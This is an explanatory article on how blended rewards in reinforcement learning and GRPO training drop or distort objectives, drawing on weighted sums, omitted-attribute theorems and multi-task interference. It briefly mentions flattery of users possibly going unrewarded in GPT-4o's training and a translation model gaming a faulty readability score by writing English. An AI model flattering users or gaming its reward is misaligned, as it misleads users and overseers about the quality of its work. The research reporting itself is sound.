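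Two of the three methods, linear and Chebyshev scalarisation, used weights. Linear scalarisation is the weighted sum. Chebyshev scalarisation measures how far each component falls short of an ideal value, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and picks the action whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Unlike the weighted sum, it can in principle select points in a dent. Shah and Jeewa trained an agent with each of these two methods on 11 combinations of weights, in steps of 0.1. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights. It records the returns on each component separately and learns many policies on the Pareto front in one run.

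The weighted sum found two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and the most distant one, as the geometry predicts. Chebyshev scalarisation found three and Pareto Q-learning found nine. So whenever the submarine reached an optimal solution under any of the 11 settings of the weighted sum, it either saved as much time as possible or ignored time to get the largest prize.

Hypervolume, the aggregate measure researchers commonly use for such comparisons, reflected little of this difference. It is the area, measured from a fixed reference point, of all outcomes that at least one of the solutions found equals or improves on. The weighted sum missed eight of the ten solutions but still reached a hypervolume of 777.66 out of a possible 801.84, or 97 percent.

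Chebyshev scalarisation did worse than theory predicts, and Shah and Jeewa suspect that it favours certain regions of the front. Shu and colleagues describe a more basic problem with non-linear combinations. Standard learning methods estimate an action's value by adding the next step's reward to the value of what follows, which is not valid when a non-linear function combines the components. Both weighted methods also found some solutions during training and then lost them, so the shape of the front cannot explain every missing solution.

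In a second environment, Four-Room, the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev scalarisation, reversing the order seen in Deep Sea Treasure. Four-Room has three reward components and an unknown Pareto front. The weighted sum found more solutions (12 against 9 in the results table, 14 against 11 in the text) and covered a larger hypervolume (71.38 against 49). Pareto Q-learning could not run in Four-Room because it stores a table entry for every combination of situation and action, and there are too many. The Deep Sea Treasure result is good evidence that a weighted sum misses compromises when the front sags inwards, but it doesn't show how often real tasks have such a front. Both environments are also small grids, much simpler than the tasks on which developers train neural networks with blended rewards.

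### When a component has no weight at all

Everything so far assumes that the designer included every goal in the sum. A goal the designer leaves out has a weight of zero, as may have happened with the goal of not flattering users in GPT-4o's training.

Such omissions are normal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards with contracts, which rarely cover every eventuality because complete ones are impossible or too expensive to write. It argues that perfect reward specification is also routinely impossible, partly because engineers don't know how to implement some rewards. Economists have studied the consequences among people for decades. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces the link to work such as Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in which an employer sets incentives but observes the worker's actions only imperfectly, and the worker concentrates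 on what the employer can measure.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens to an omitted goal under perfect optimization. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot receives a proxy reward that includes only some of these attributes. All L attributes draw on a common limited resource, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

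Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could get more reward by lowering it slightly and using the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system for online content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four values can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard. The figures below use invented starting values and assume that no attribute can fall below zero.

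| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | All four added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The real total rises at first because the system initially neglected revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising but the real total falls, ending below its starting value. Adding the omitted attributes, diversity and well-being, to the proxy with a small weight barely helps. With a weight of 0.1 on each, against 1 each on revenue and engagement, diversity and well-being end at about 0.7 and the real total ends at about 15.5, still below its starting value.

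The loss is moderate here because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal", for instance if the person hardly cares about it. Their second theorem gives two conditions for a severe loss. First, for any level of overall value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes overall value below any given level. The first condition tends to hold when people value further increases in each attribute less as they get more of it, and each attribute becomes harder to raise.

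Even with a small positive weight on well-being, a large enough fall in well-being would reduce the blended reward by more than a little extra revenue adds. This is no longer true when the weight is zero, because the blended reward then ignores well-being entirely.

The theorems are less informative about an agent that is still far from its limits. An agent that wastes resources at first can improve both the rewarded and the omitted attributes for a long time. The model also assumes that the attributes compete. An omitted attribute that the agent needs to earn the reward, such as grammatical sentences in a correct explanation, will not fall to its minimum.

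Another assumption is that the proxy stays fixed, but in practice designers revise their rewards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revision can guarantee improvement if the designer always rewards the attributes that matter most in the current state, and the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the revisions. In the recommendation example, a designer who stopped at the midpoint would keep all the gains. Constraints that hold the omitted attributes steady can also help, but the robot must know what to leave alone.

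### Is a single number enough?

The problems with weighted sums have led to a wider dispute about whether agents should learn from a single number. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that maximizing one reward in a rich environment is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They give the example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, it needs perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, memory, motor control, and the social skill to encourage children to make less mess. Nobody has to reward these abilities separately or choose weights for them. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing. In Go, it learned to balance attack with defence and influence with territory, skills that earlier researchers had not formalized satisfactorily.

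This is a good argument for abilities that serve a common goal. In Go, the goal of winning determines how much attack and defence matter in each position, and a program that neglected defence would lose games. The argument is weaker for goals that people value for their own sake. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness might reach perfect cleanliness sooner by throwing away the dirty plates, because it gets no reward for keeping them. Silver and colleagues answer that one reward can also represent "weighted combinations of objectives". They regard learning from several objectives as a special case of maximizing a single reward, and argue that solving the general problem would also solve the special cases.

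Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, instead treat the single number as the special case, since a list of rewards may contain one entry or many. They accept that one can always add up objectives with weights, but object that maximising the sum can't reach every compromise, for the geometric reason above. Some preferences also can't be expressed as a single number. The standard example is a lexicographic preference, such as "the safer option always wins, and speed only breaks ties". If safety can only be 0 or 1, a large enough weight on safety reproduces this preference for single episodes, but not for averages over episodes, where a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a tiny loss of safety.

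Vamplew and colleagues also note that the brain values food more when an animal is hungry and drink more when it is thirsty, so the relative weights of its drives change with the situation. This counts against fixed weights more than against a single reward, because a designer could make a single reward depend on the animal's hunger. Their point about changing goals is harder to answer. An agent that has received only the total reward has learned nothing about the separate components, so it must learn again when the designer changes the weights, whereas one that learned the components separately can adjust almost at once.

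The geometric objection applies to weighted sums, but not to every way of combining the scores into one number. In the cleaning example with increasing returns, a designer could multiply the two scores instead of adding them. Either extreme would then earn 0, and the even split would earn 0.0625, the most possible in a single day. Silver and colleagues are right that a single reward can favour a balanced policy if the designer finds a suitable formula. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* mentions thresholds and other non-linear formulas.

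*Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley on the same dispute, describes the drawbacks of such formulas. The agent often cannot receive its reward until the end of the episode, when the final score on every component is known, and this slows learning. It may also need to keep track of what it has earned on each component so far, in which case it might as well learn from the components directly. A reward combined in advance also limits what the agent can maximize. Training on the product of the two cleaning scores favours the even split every day. The coin toss would be better for an owner who cares only about long-run averages, because the product of its average scores is 0.25. But training would reject it, because the product on each single day is 0.

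The post also concedes that learning from several rewards generally takes more computation, increasingly so as their number grows, and that its algorithms are less mature. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) examine the older claim that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. They specify the requirements that a set of goals must meet for the claim to hold, without confirming or refuting the claim itself.

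## Why can training drop a component that the best policy would keep?

Training can drop a component even when the policy with the highest blended reward would keep it, because each update compares only a few sampled answers, not whole policies. If one component accounts for most of the differences in blended reward among those answers, it also determines most of the update, and the score on another component can stall or fall.

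### Weight times spread

Take one group of answers to the same question. Let r_k,i be the score of answer i on component k, and let m_k and σ_k be the mean and standard deviation of that component within the group. The standard deviation of the blended reward is σ_R. Because the blended reward is a sum, GRPO's advantage splits into one term per component:

A_i = w1·(r_1,i − m_1)/σ_R + ... + wn·(r_n,i − m_n)/σ_R

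Multiplying and dividing each term by that component's own standard deviation gives

A_i = (w1·σ_1/σ_R)·z_1,i + ... + (wn·σ_n/σ_R)·z_n,i, where z_k,i = (r_k,i − m_k)/σ_k

The z values have a typical size of 1 for every component that varies, and σ_R is the same in every term. So a component's influence on the advantages is proportional to its effective weight, w_k·σ_k, which is its weight times its spread within the group.

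For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p, the spread is √(p(1 − p)). If a model meets the format half the time and answers correctly 2 percent of the time, the spreads are 0.5 and 0.14. At equal weights, format then has about 3.6 times as much influence on training as correctness. A developer could weight correctness 3.6 times as heavily to compensate, but the spreads change as the model learns, so that weight would soon be wrong.

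Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FlowTTS-GRPO*, trained speech synthesisers at Alibaba with separate rewards for likeness to a speaker's voice, intelligibility and sound quality. The measured spreads of these rewards differed, so a plain weighted sum would not have reflected the intended weights. The team therefore divided each reward by its spread before weighting it.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the rule for very large groups. If the components are uncorrelated, the correlation between a component and the advantage equals the component's spread divided by the spread of the total. For two components with spreads of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage is almost a copy of the second component.

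Any source of spread in a reward can increase its influence on training, including noise. Ichihara and colleagues tested GRPO on a bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly picks one of 50 options and receives its rewards at once. All three rewards depended on the same underlying quality of the option, but their random noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. The rewards did not conflict, since an option that was good on one was good on all three, but noise in the first obscured the information in the others. An erratic learned score can likewise dominate a language model's updates without helping it learn.

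Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment is more striking but harder to interpret. They rewarded three small models for accurate and readable translation from English into Japanese. In the run for which they plot the spreads, readability varied more than accuracy throughout. Accuracy fell and readability rose in all three models. The model based on Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, its English paraphrase scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, a total of 1.56, while a proper Japanese translation of the same passage scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. The English text earned the higher total reward, so a better training method that maximised the same sum could also have learned to write English. The readability score was also faulty, since it gave nearly full marks to text in the wrong language.

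The simple rule assumes that components vary independently. *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that the variance of the total also includes the covariances between components, which are negative when answers that do well on one tend to do badly on another. Suppose 90 percent of a model's wrong answers are short, but only 20 percent of its correct ones are. If correctness and brevity each earn 1 point, correct answers average only 0.3 points more than wrong ones, because they average 0.7 less on brevity. If brevity earns 1.5 points, correct answers average 0.05 less overall, and the updates start to make them rarer. The best policy might well give answers that are both short and correct, but the model rarely produces such answers at this stage.

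### Components that almost never or almost always succeed

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that, for a single pass-or-fail reward, GRPO's signal is strongest at a success rate of one half. It weakens towards both ends:

| Success rate | Spread | Groups of 16 answers with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0 | None |
| 2% or 98% | 0.14 | 28% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30 | 81% |
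| 50% | 0.50 | Nearly all |

If all the answers in a group score the same on one component of a blended reward, that component adds nothing to their advantages. Doubling the weight on correctness therefore has no effect when none of the answers is correct. The other components still vary, so training keeps changing the network based on those components alone.

At a success rate of 2 percent, 72 percent of groups contain no correct answer, so the signal for correctness comes entirely from the other 28 percent. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a signal carried by rare mixed groups is noisy relative to its average size. If the few correct answers in a batch happen to be badly formatted, the update can make them less likely.

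These figures assume that every question is equally hard, so they can overstate the influence of correctness. A model that always solves half of its questions and never solves the others has an overall success rate of 50 percent, but correctness does not vary within any group of answers to the same question. Length and format often do vary within a group, whereas correctness depends heavily on the question.

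When a component that always succeeds starts to fail in some samples, its spread rises above zero and training corrects the failures. But once a component has fallen to zero, the model no longer produces the successes that training would need to reinforce. A temporary loss can then become permanent, even though the best policy would keep the component.

Saturation falls between these extremes, when a component is nearly at its maximum but still varies a little. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that fixed weights ignore how much a component can still improve. At equal weights, a format reward that succeeds 98 percent of the time influences training as much as a correctness reward that succeeds 2 percent of the time, because both have a standard deviation of 0.14.

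GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse. Suppose none of 16 answers is correct and one of them breaks the format. Format is then the only source of variation in reward, so the faulty answer gets an advantage of about −3.9, just as it would if format were the only reward. The weight on format cancels out because it multiplies both the differences in reward and the standard deviation that GRPO divides them by. If format succeeds 90 percent of the time and correctness 2 percent, independently of each other, format alone determines the update in 59 percent of groups of 16, and correctness alone in 5 percent.

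Some of this influence is useful because it keeps the saturated component from declining. Wang, Chen and colleagues reduced the weight of each reward as it approached its maximum. In 10 of 15 comparisons, their models exceeded the length limit more often than models trained without this reduction, although they never exceeded it in more than 1.7 percent of answers.

### Distinctions lost in the sum

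Summing the components before normalising them also removes information. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA show this with the smallest possible case, in which GRPO compares two answers and each can earn two pass-or-fail rewards, for a total of 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two answers | What happened | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The second answer is better by one reward | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | The second answer is better by both rewards | −0.71 and 0.71 |
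| 1 and 2 | The second answer has both rewards, the first has one | −0.71 and 0.71 |

With two answers, the advantages depend only on which total was higher. (The value is 0.71 rather than 1 because Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers.) They argue that an answer that wins on both rewards should be reinforced more strongly than one that wins on a single reward. In their summary for ICML, a machine-learning conference that accepted the work in 2026, they say that GRPO "silently breaks the learning signal" when developers reuse it in this way.

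Larger groups preserve more of the distinctions between answers, but not all of them. If two of three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, every total is 1, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group even though both rewards varied.

It is less clear how much harm this does. Even with a single reward, GRPO treats scores of 0 and 1 like scores of 0 and 2, and it often works well. Training also averages over thousands of groups, so if correct answers earn higher totals on average, they still become more frequent, even if many individual comparisons don't show why an answer scored higher. Liu and colleagues count how many different advantages a method can produce, which measures the loss of detail but not its effect on the final model. That effect has to be judged from their training runs.

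### The easier reward comes first

Liu and colleagues trained three language models on about 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 answers per problem. An answer earned 1 for being correct and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, and the two rewards had equal weight. The models could write up to 32,000 tokens in the tests, so the trained models kept their answers short without being cut off.

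On the smallest model, the length reward reached its maximum within roughly the first 100 steps, and correctness dropped over the same period. Correctness then recovered, but after about 400 steps it began to decline again and the longest answers grew sharply. The results after training were worst on AIME, a demanding competition for American secondary-school students:

| Model, trained with GRPO | AIME accuracy before and after | AIME answers over 4,000 tokens, before and after |
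|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% → 23.1% | 91.5% → 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% → 50.2% | 85.6% → 2.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% → 54.6% | 71.3% → 2.5% |

For Qwen3-4B, the average blended reward on these problems rose from 0.92 to 1.52 while accuracy fell by nine points.

Unequal spreads and lost distinctions cannot fully explain the early drop in correctness. Liu and colleagues also trained with a variant that normalises each reward separately, which gives both rewards the same spread and keeps more distinctions. Correctness still dropped at first in that run, though it recovered better, and the length reward again reached its maximum within about 100 steps.

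A likely reason is that rewards can improve at different rates even when they have equal influence on the model's updates. A model can shorten its answers by making much the same change on every problem, such as skipping a second check of its work. Getting better at mathematics requires different changes for different problems, so the updates from one problem help less with the next. Wang, Chen and colleagues saw a similar order in their own runs with separately normalised rewards, where correctness improved substantially only once the length reward was near its maximum.

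### Why a smaller weight changed little

The obvious remedy is to lower the weight on the easy reward. Liu and colleagues tried this on DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. These are their results with GRPO:

| Weight on length | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
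| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 68.7% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 68.8% |

Reducing the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of over-long answers. Reducing it to 0.25 had a clear effect, but 95 percent of AIME answers were still within the limit.

The cancellation described above explains part of this. When all 16 answers to a question are wrong, or all are correct, only length varies, and GRPO produces the same advantages with a weight of 0.25 as with 1. The weight matters only in groups where correctness varies too. But the weights also had little effect on length in the runs with separate normalisation, where they do not cancel. Another reason may be that nothing opposes the length reward in groups where correctness is constant. A smaller weight then slows the shortening of answers, but 500 steps are still enough to complete it.

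The weights did make some difference to accuracy. With equal weights, AIME accuracy fell by 5.2 points, although the five-benchmark average rose by 0.3. AIME accuracy then rose with each reduction in weight, by 3.1 points in all, recovering more than half of that loss. This is only suggestive, because the test has 30 problems and one problem is worth 3.3 points.

### When format was the component that lost

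Correctness can also be the stronger component. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. The correctness score ran from −3 to 3 and the format score was 0 or 1, so at equal weight correctness could vary six times as much as format. Before this training, the model also used the right format in fewer than 5 percent of its test answers.

Standard GRPO still raised correct formatting to 76 percent, averaged over five runs. Liu and colleagues then removed the division by the standard deviation, a change some developers make to keep very easy and very hard questions from getting extra weight. Without the division, the correctness reward in training rose higher than under standard GRPO, but correct formatting fell to 0 percent on the test. Average tool-calling accuracy was 29.3 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for standard GRPO and 17.9 percent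 before training.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but effective weights explain it more specifically. Dividing by a group's standard deviation scales both components equally, so it cannot change the balance between them within that group, but it does change how much each group counts. For a single pass-or-fail reward, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that the update grows with the group's standard deviation if GRPO divides by it, and with the square of the standard deviation if GRPO does not.

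For example, half the answers in one group might be correctly formatted, with all having the same correctness score. In another group, half might score 3 for correctness and half −3, with all having the same format. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both groups. Without the division, they are +0.5 and −0.5 in the first group and +3 and −3 in the second. Removing the division therefore weakens the training signal for format in groups where only format varies, while correctness dominates the other groups. Rescaling correctness to run from 0 to 1 would test this explanation. If format still fell to zero, the range of the scores would not be the main cause.

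Removing the division does not always harm the component with less spread. Ichihara and colleagues found that it reduced the imbalance for all three models in the Japanese translation task. For the Llama model, accuracy ended at 0.63 instead of 0.60 and readability at 0.77 instead of 0.90. But removing the division made the same model's Chinese translations slightly less accurate, and it did not solve the problem in their bandit task.

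### How much of the lost accuracy was the price of brevity?

Some of the accuracy the mathematics models lost may have been unavoidable. If a problem takes 6,000 tokens to solve, no policy can solve it within 4,000, and a designer who sets that limit has accepted the loss. The pattern across benchmarks fits this explanation. Qwen3-4B lost nine points on AIME, where most of its original answers were over the limit, but only 0.7 points on the easier MATH benchmark. It gained 0.7 to 1.7 points on the other three. But weak training signals would produce much the same pattern, because hard problems also yield fewer groups with both correct and wrong answers.

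A better test is whether another model trained from the same starting point achieved higher accuracy with no more over-long answers. If so, brevity did not require the whole loss. The runs with separate normalisation provide such cases on AIME:

- For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the loss under GRPO was 6.7 points, and at least 6.3 of them were avoidable.
- For DeepSeek-R1-7B, at least 4.2 of 5.2 points were avoidable, using the best suitable run from the weight experiment.
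- For Qwen3-4B, the runs show only 2.3 of 9.1 points to be avoidable.

So faulty training probably explains most of the loss in the two DeepSeek models, while most of the loss in Qwen3-4B could be a real trade-off. The comparison is rough because the gaps are one or two AIME problems, and picking the best of several runs for the 7B model inflates its result.

DeepSeek-R1-7B could also improve on its original accuracy. When Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only on correct answers and normalised the rewards separately, it reached 57.7 percent on AIME, with 12.3 percent of answers over the length limit. But the original equal-weight sum of rewards would give this model about 1.45 on AIME, less than the 1.48 of the model trained with plain GRPO. A designer who prefers the more accurate model therefore has to change the reward as well as the training method. Liu and colleagues do not report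 a run rewarded for correctness alone, which would show how accurate the model could have become without a length limit.

Wang, Chen and colleagues report a second comparison with a stricter length reward, which began to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. After training with GRPO, the model scored 33.2 percent and its answers averaged 834 tokens. When training put less weight on nearly saturated rewards, it scored 49.9 percent and its answers averaged 856 tokens. The answers were almost the same length, so brevity cannot explain the gap of nearly 17 points.

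But on AIME, even the better model scored only 28.3 percent, down from 50.0 percent before training. The drop could mean that hard problems need longer answers, but the 50.0 percent figure is doubtful. Wang, Chen and colleagues cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, and Liu and colleagues found that what appears to be the same model went over 4,000 tokens on 86 percent of its AIME answers. Such a model seems unlikely to solve half the problems before the cut-off, unless the two teams prompted it very differently.

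### Credit for the wrong words

GRPO also introduces error after it computes the advantage, because it applies the same advantage to every token in an answer, although each reward usually depends on only a few of them. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool call with all the right arguments but a missing format tag. The penalty for the missing tag also makes the correct arguments less likely.

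Training can also reinforce the wrong part of an answer. Suppose a model writes database queries and earns one point each for the right format, for a query that runs and for the right result. One answer has the right format and runs, but selects the wrong column, so it earns 2 points. If the other three answers in its group earn 1, 1 and 0, this answer gets an advantage of +1.41, and the update makes the wrong column more likely along with the rest of the answer.

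Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Vision-SR1*, which rewards a model both for describing an image and for then answering a question about it. They argue that adding the two rewards gives a "sparse and entangled" signal, because the sum doesn't show which part earned the reward. They therefore compute separate advantages for the description and the answer.

In principle, these errors average out. A wrong column sometimes receives credit, but over many samples the right column receives more, because it also earns the point for the result. Misplaced credit therefore mainly slows learning. It can still lead the model to neglect the harder reward if training ends too early, or if the model stops trying alternatives before that reward has had much effect.

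Zhai and colleagues estimated how much this matters by giving each reward's advantage mainly to the tokens that affect it. To find them, they ran the model over its own answer twice, with and without the information used to check that reward, and measured how much its predictions changed at each token. On six sets of database questions, average accuracy compared as follows:

| Model | GRPO | Separate normalisation | Separate normalisation and targeted credit |
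|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 65.4% | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% |

Targeted credit added 1.3 and 1.6 points. In tests of following instructions, it added 1.2 points for one model and 0.7 for another, and the smaller gain is about the size of the variation between repeated runs. Misplaced credit therefore seems to do some harm in these tasks, but not much. Even plain GRPO raised the 3B model's accuracy from 53.9 to 65.4 percent, so the experiment is evidence that misplaced credit slows learning, not that it makes training drop a component.

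## How do tasks that share one network interfere with each other?

Tasks that share one network train the same parameters, so an update that improves performance on one task can worsen it on another. The tasks also split the available training. If the network ends up worse at a task than it would have been after learning that task alone, this is called negative transfer.

### Measuring negative transfer

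For task k, let S_k be the score of a network trained on that task alone, and J_k the score on the same task after joint training. Negative transfer is the difference:

N_k = S_k − J_k

If N_k is below zero, training with the other tasks helped task k, which is called positive transfer. Measuring N_k requires a separate run on each task, so you cannot determine it from the curves of a joint run alone.

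Whether sharing a network seems to hurt a task depends on what is held equal between the joint run and the single-task run. In an invented example with five tasks in equal shares, a network trained on one task alone scores 60 percent after 200 steps and 68 percent after 1,000. A joint run of 1,000 steps, which includes about 200 steps' worth of practice on that task, scores 64 percent, so it does better than the single-task run with equal practice and worse than the one with equal total steps. A joint network five times as large scores 67 percent.

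| What the comparison holds equal | Alone | Jointly | N_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on this task and size of each network | 60 | 64 | −4 |
| Computation in each run and size of each network | 68 | 64 | +4 |
| Practice on this task and total parameters over all tasks | 60 | 67 | −7 |

The first row comes closest to isolating the effect of sharing, because it adds only the other tasks' data. The second row shows how much performance drops when a run of the same length has to cover four more tasks. The third accounts for five separate networks having five times as many parameters as one.

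*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters. After supervised training on 14 million examples, the model was trained with GRPO in five domains. Five experts each trained on one domain for 400 steps, and a joint model trained on the pooled data for 1,000 steps.

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | Expert for this domain | Joint model | N_k |
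|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 56.04 | 77.66 | 81.20 | −3.54 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.30 | 70.42 | 73.39 | −2.97 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.92 | 65.00 | 63.21 | +1.79 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 52.00 | 58.86 | 56.57 | +2.29 |
| HLE (science) | 5.75 | 6.26 | 7.18 | −0.92 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.68 | 53.79 | 53.62 | +0.17 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.48 | 90.94 | 93.53 | −2.59 |
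| IFBench (following instructions) | 38.44 | 59.52 | 61.22 | −1.70 |
| BFCL v3 (using tools) | 50.05 | 59.14 | 60.74 | −1.60 |

Only coding shows negative transfer of more than a fraction of a point, and the joint model still improved on its starting point there. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, the joint model scored one point higher than the experts. These differences are small enough to warrant caution, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points.

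The joint model may also have done worse at coding than the coding expert mostly because it trained on fewer coding questions, rather than because of interference. If the joint run drew questions in proportion to the size of each dataset, it used about 28,000 coding questions, while the coding expert trained on 51,200. But by the same estimate the joint model trained on even fewer tool-use questions, about 15,000 against 51,200, and it still beat the tool-use expert.

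*To Mix or To Merge* also compares the joint model with five experts trained for only 200 steps each, so that both sides had 1,000 steps in total. In this comparison, the joint model did better by an average of 4.15 points. GPU time was less evenly matched, because a coding step took about 16 GPU hours and a science step less than three. Judging by the 400-step runs, the five shorter runs would have taken about 7,900 GPU hours in total, compared with 10,050 for the joint run.

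### Other measurements in language models

*One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports a less favourable result for joint training with another model from the same family, Qwen3-4B. It compares one model trained with GRPO on four domains with separate models trained with GRPO on each domain. The joint model did clearly worse than the separate models in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and worse by a smaller margin in code. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in *To Mix or To Merge*, where coding was the domain that did worse under joint training.

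The starting models differed, and so did the mixtures, since only one of them contained open-ended chat. The length of the runs could matter just as much. At the same step number, a model in a joint run has had less training on each domain than a model trained on that domain separately, so some of the gap between their training curves may be due to delay rather than interference. Mixing rules also vary. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) puts equal amounts of data from four domains into every joint batch, whereas pooling datasets gives the model the most training on the largest one. Unless both sets of results come from the same model, mixture and training budget, comparing them can't establish how common negative transfer is.

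Interference was milder in a study of more closely related tasks. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to grade answers in 47 language varieties on four qualities: fluency, tone, local tone and local factual accuracy. They measured its agreement with human raters using macro-F1, which weights the five possible grades equally. Joint training worked about as well as separate training for three of the qualities. On local factual accuracy, separate training raised the model's initial score of 22.5 by 0.6 points, while joint training lowered it.

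N_k was more than 0.6 for factual accuracy, but the model hardly learned this task even when trained on it alone, so joint training explains at most a small part of the poor score. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that the model needs search or other outside tools to check local facts.

Researchers also measure how training on one domain alone changes a model's score on the others. This differs from N_k because the other domains get no practice. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised the average puzzle score from 9.07 to 24.08 in one model and 21.13 in another. In the second model, the coding score fell from 67.46 to 29.59. *When Domains Interact* (2026), which used 5,000 training problems per domain, found that mathematics and science were more susceptible to harm from other domains than puzzles and logic were.

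In *To Mix or To Merge*, training on mathematics alone raised the two coding scores by 3.67 and 2.57 points instead of causing the coding collapse. The model had already seen 3.9 million coding examples in supervised training, which may have made its coding ability harder to disturb. A collapse under mathematics-only training is also weak evidence of what would happen if the run included coding questions and coding rewards.

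### Rewards of different sizes

The oldest explanation for interference is that some tasks have bigger rewards than others. In the Atari game Pong, a player receives −1, 0 or +1 at each step, while in Ms. Pac-Man a player can receive hundreds or thousands of points in a single step. The usual learning rule scales each update by the advantage, which tends to be larger when rewards are larger. An agent that learns both games with one network therefore makes far larger updates for Ms. Pac-Man, although neither game is more important.

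Developers used to deal with this by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. Van Hasselt and Hessel (2018) explain in *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* that clipping changes the agent's goal. A pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 10 points and a ghost 200 to 1,600, but after clipping both are worth 1, so the resulting agent eats pellets and never chases ghosts. Clipping also leaves differences in how often rewards arrive. A game that gives 1 point every second still produces larger returns than one that gives 1 point a minute, and the returns grow as the agent improves.

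PopArt, a method from DeepMind, rescales the returns instead. For each task i it keeps a running estimate of the mean return, μ_i, and the standard deviation, σ_i. The network predicts a normalised value n_i(s) for situation s, and training uses this advantage:

A = (G − μ_i)/σ_i − n_i(s)

If all the rewards in one game become a hundred times larger, the return G and the estimates μ_i and σ_i grow by the same factor, so the advantage stays the same once the estimates have adjusted.

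The estimates of the mean and standard deviation keep changing during training, and each change would corrupt what the network has already learned. Suppose the network outputs n = 0.5 when the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 20, so it predicts 110 points. If the estimates move to 200 and 50, the same output would mean 225 points. PopArt therefore adjusts the last layer of the value network at the same time, so that the output becomes −1.8 and the prediction stays at 110. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, the running mean went above 2,500 in the game Crazy Climber and never exceeded 15 in Bowling.

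In the experiment, one agent trained on 57 Atari games. The table gives the median score across the games, where 0 percent equals random play and 100 percent equals a human player.

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, the existing method | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

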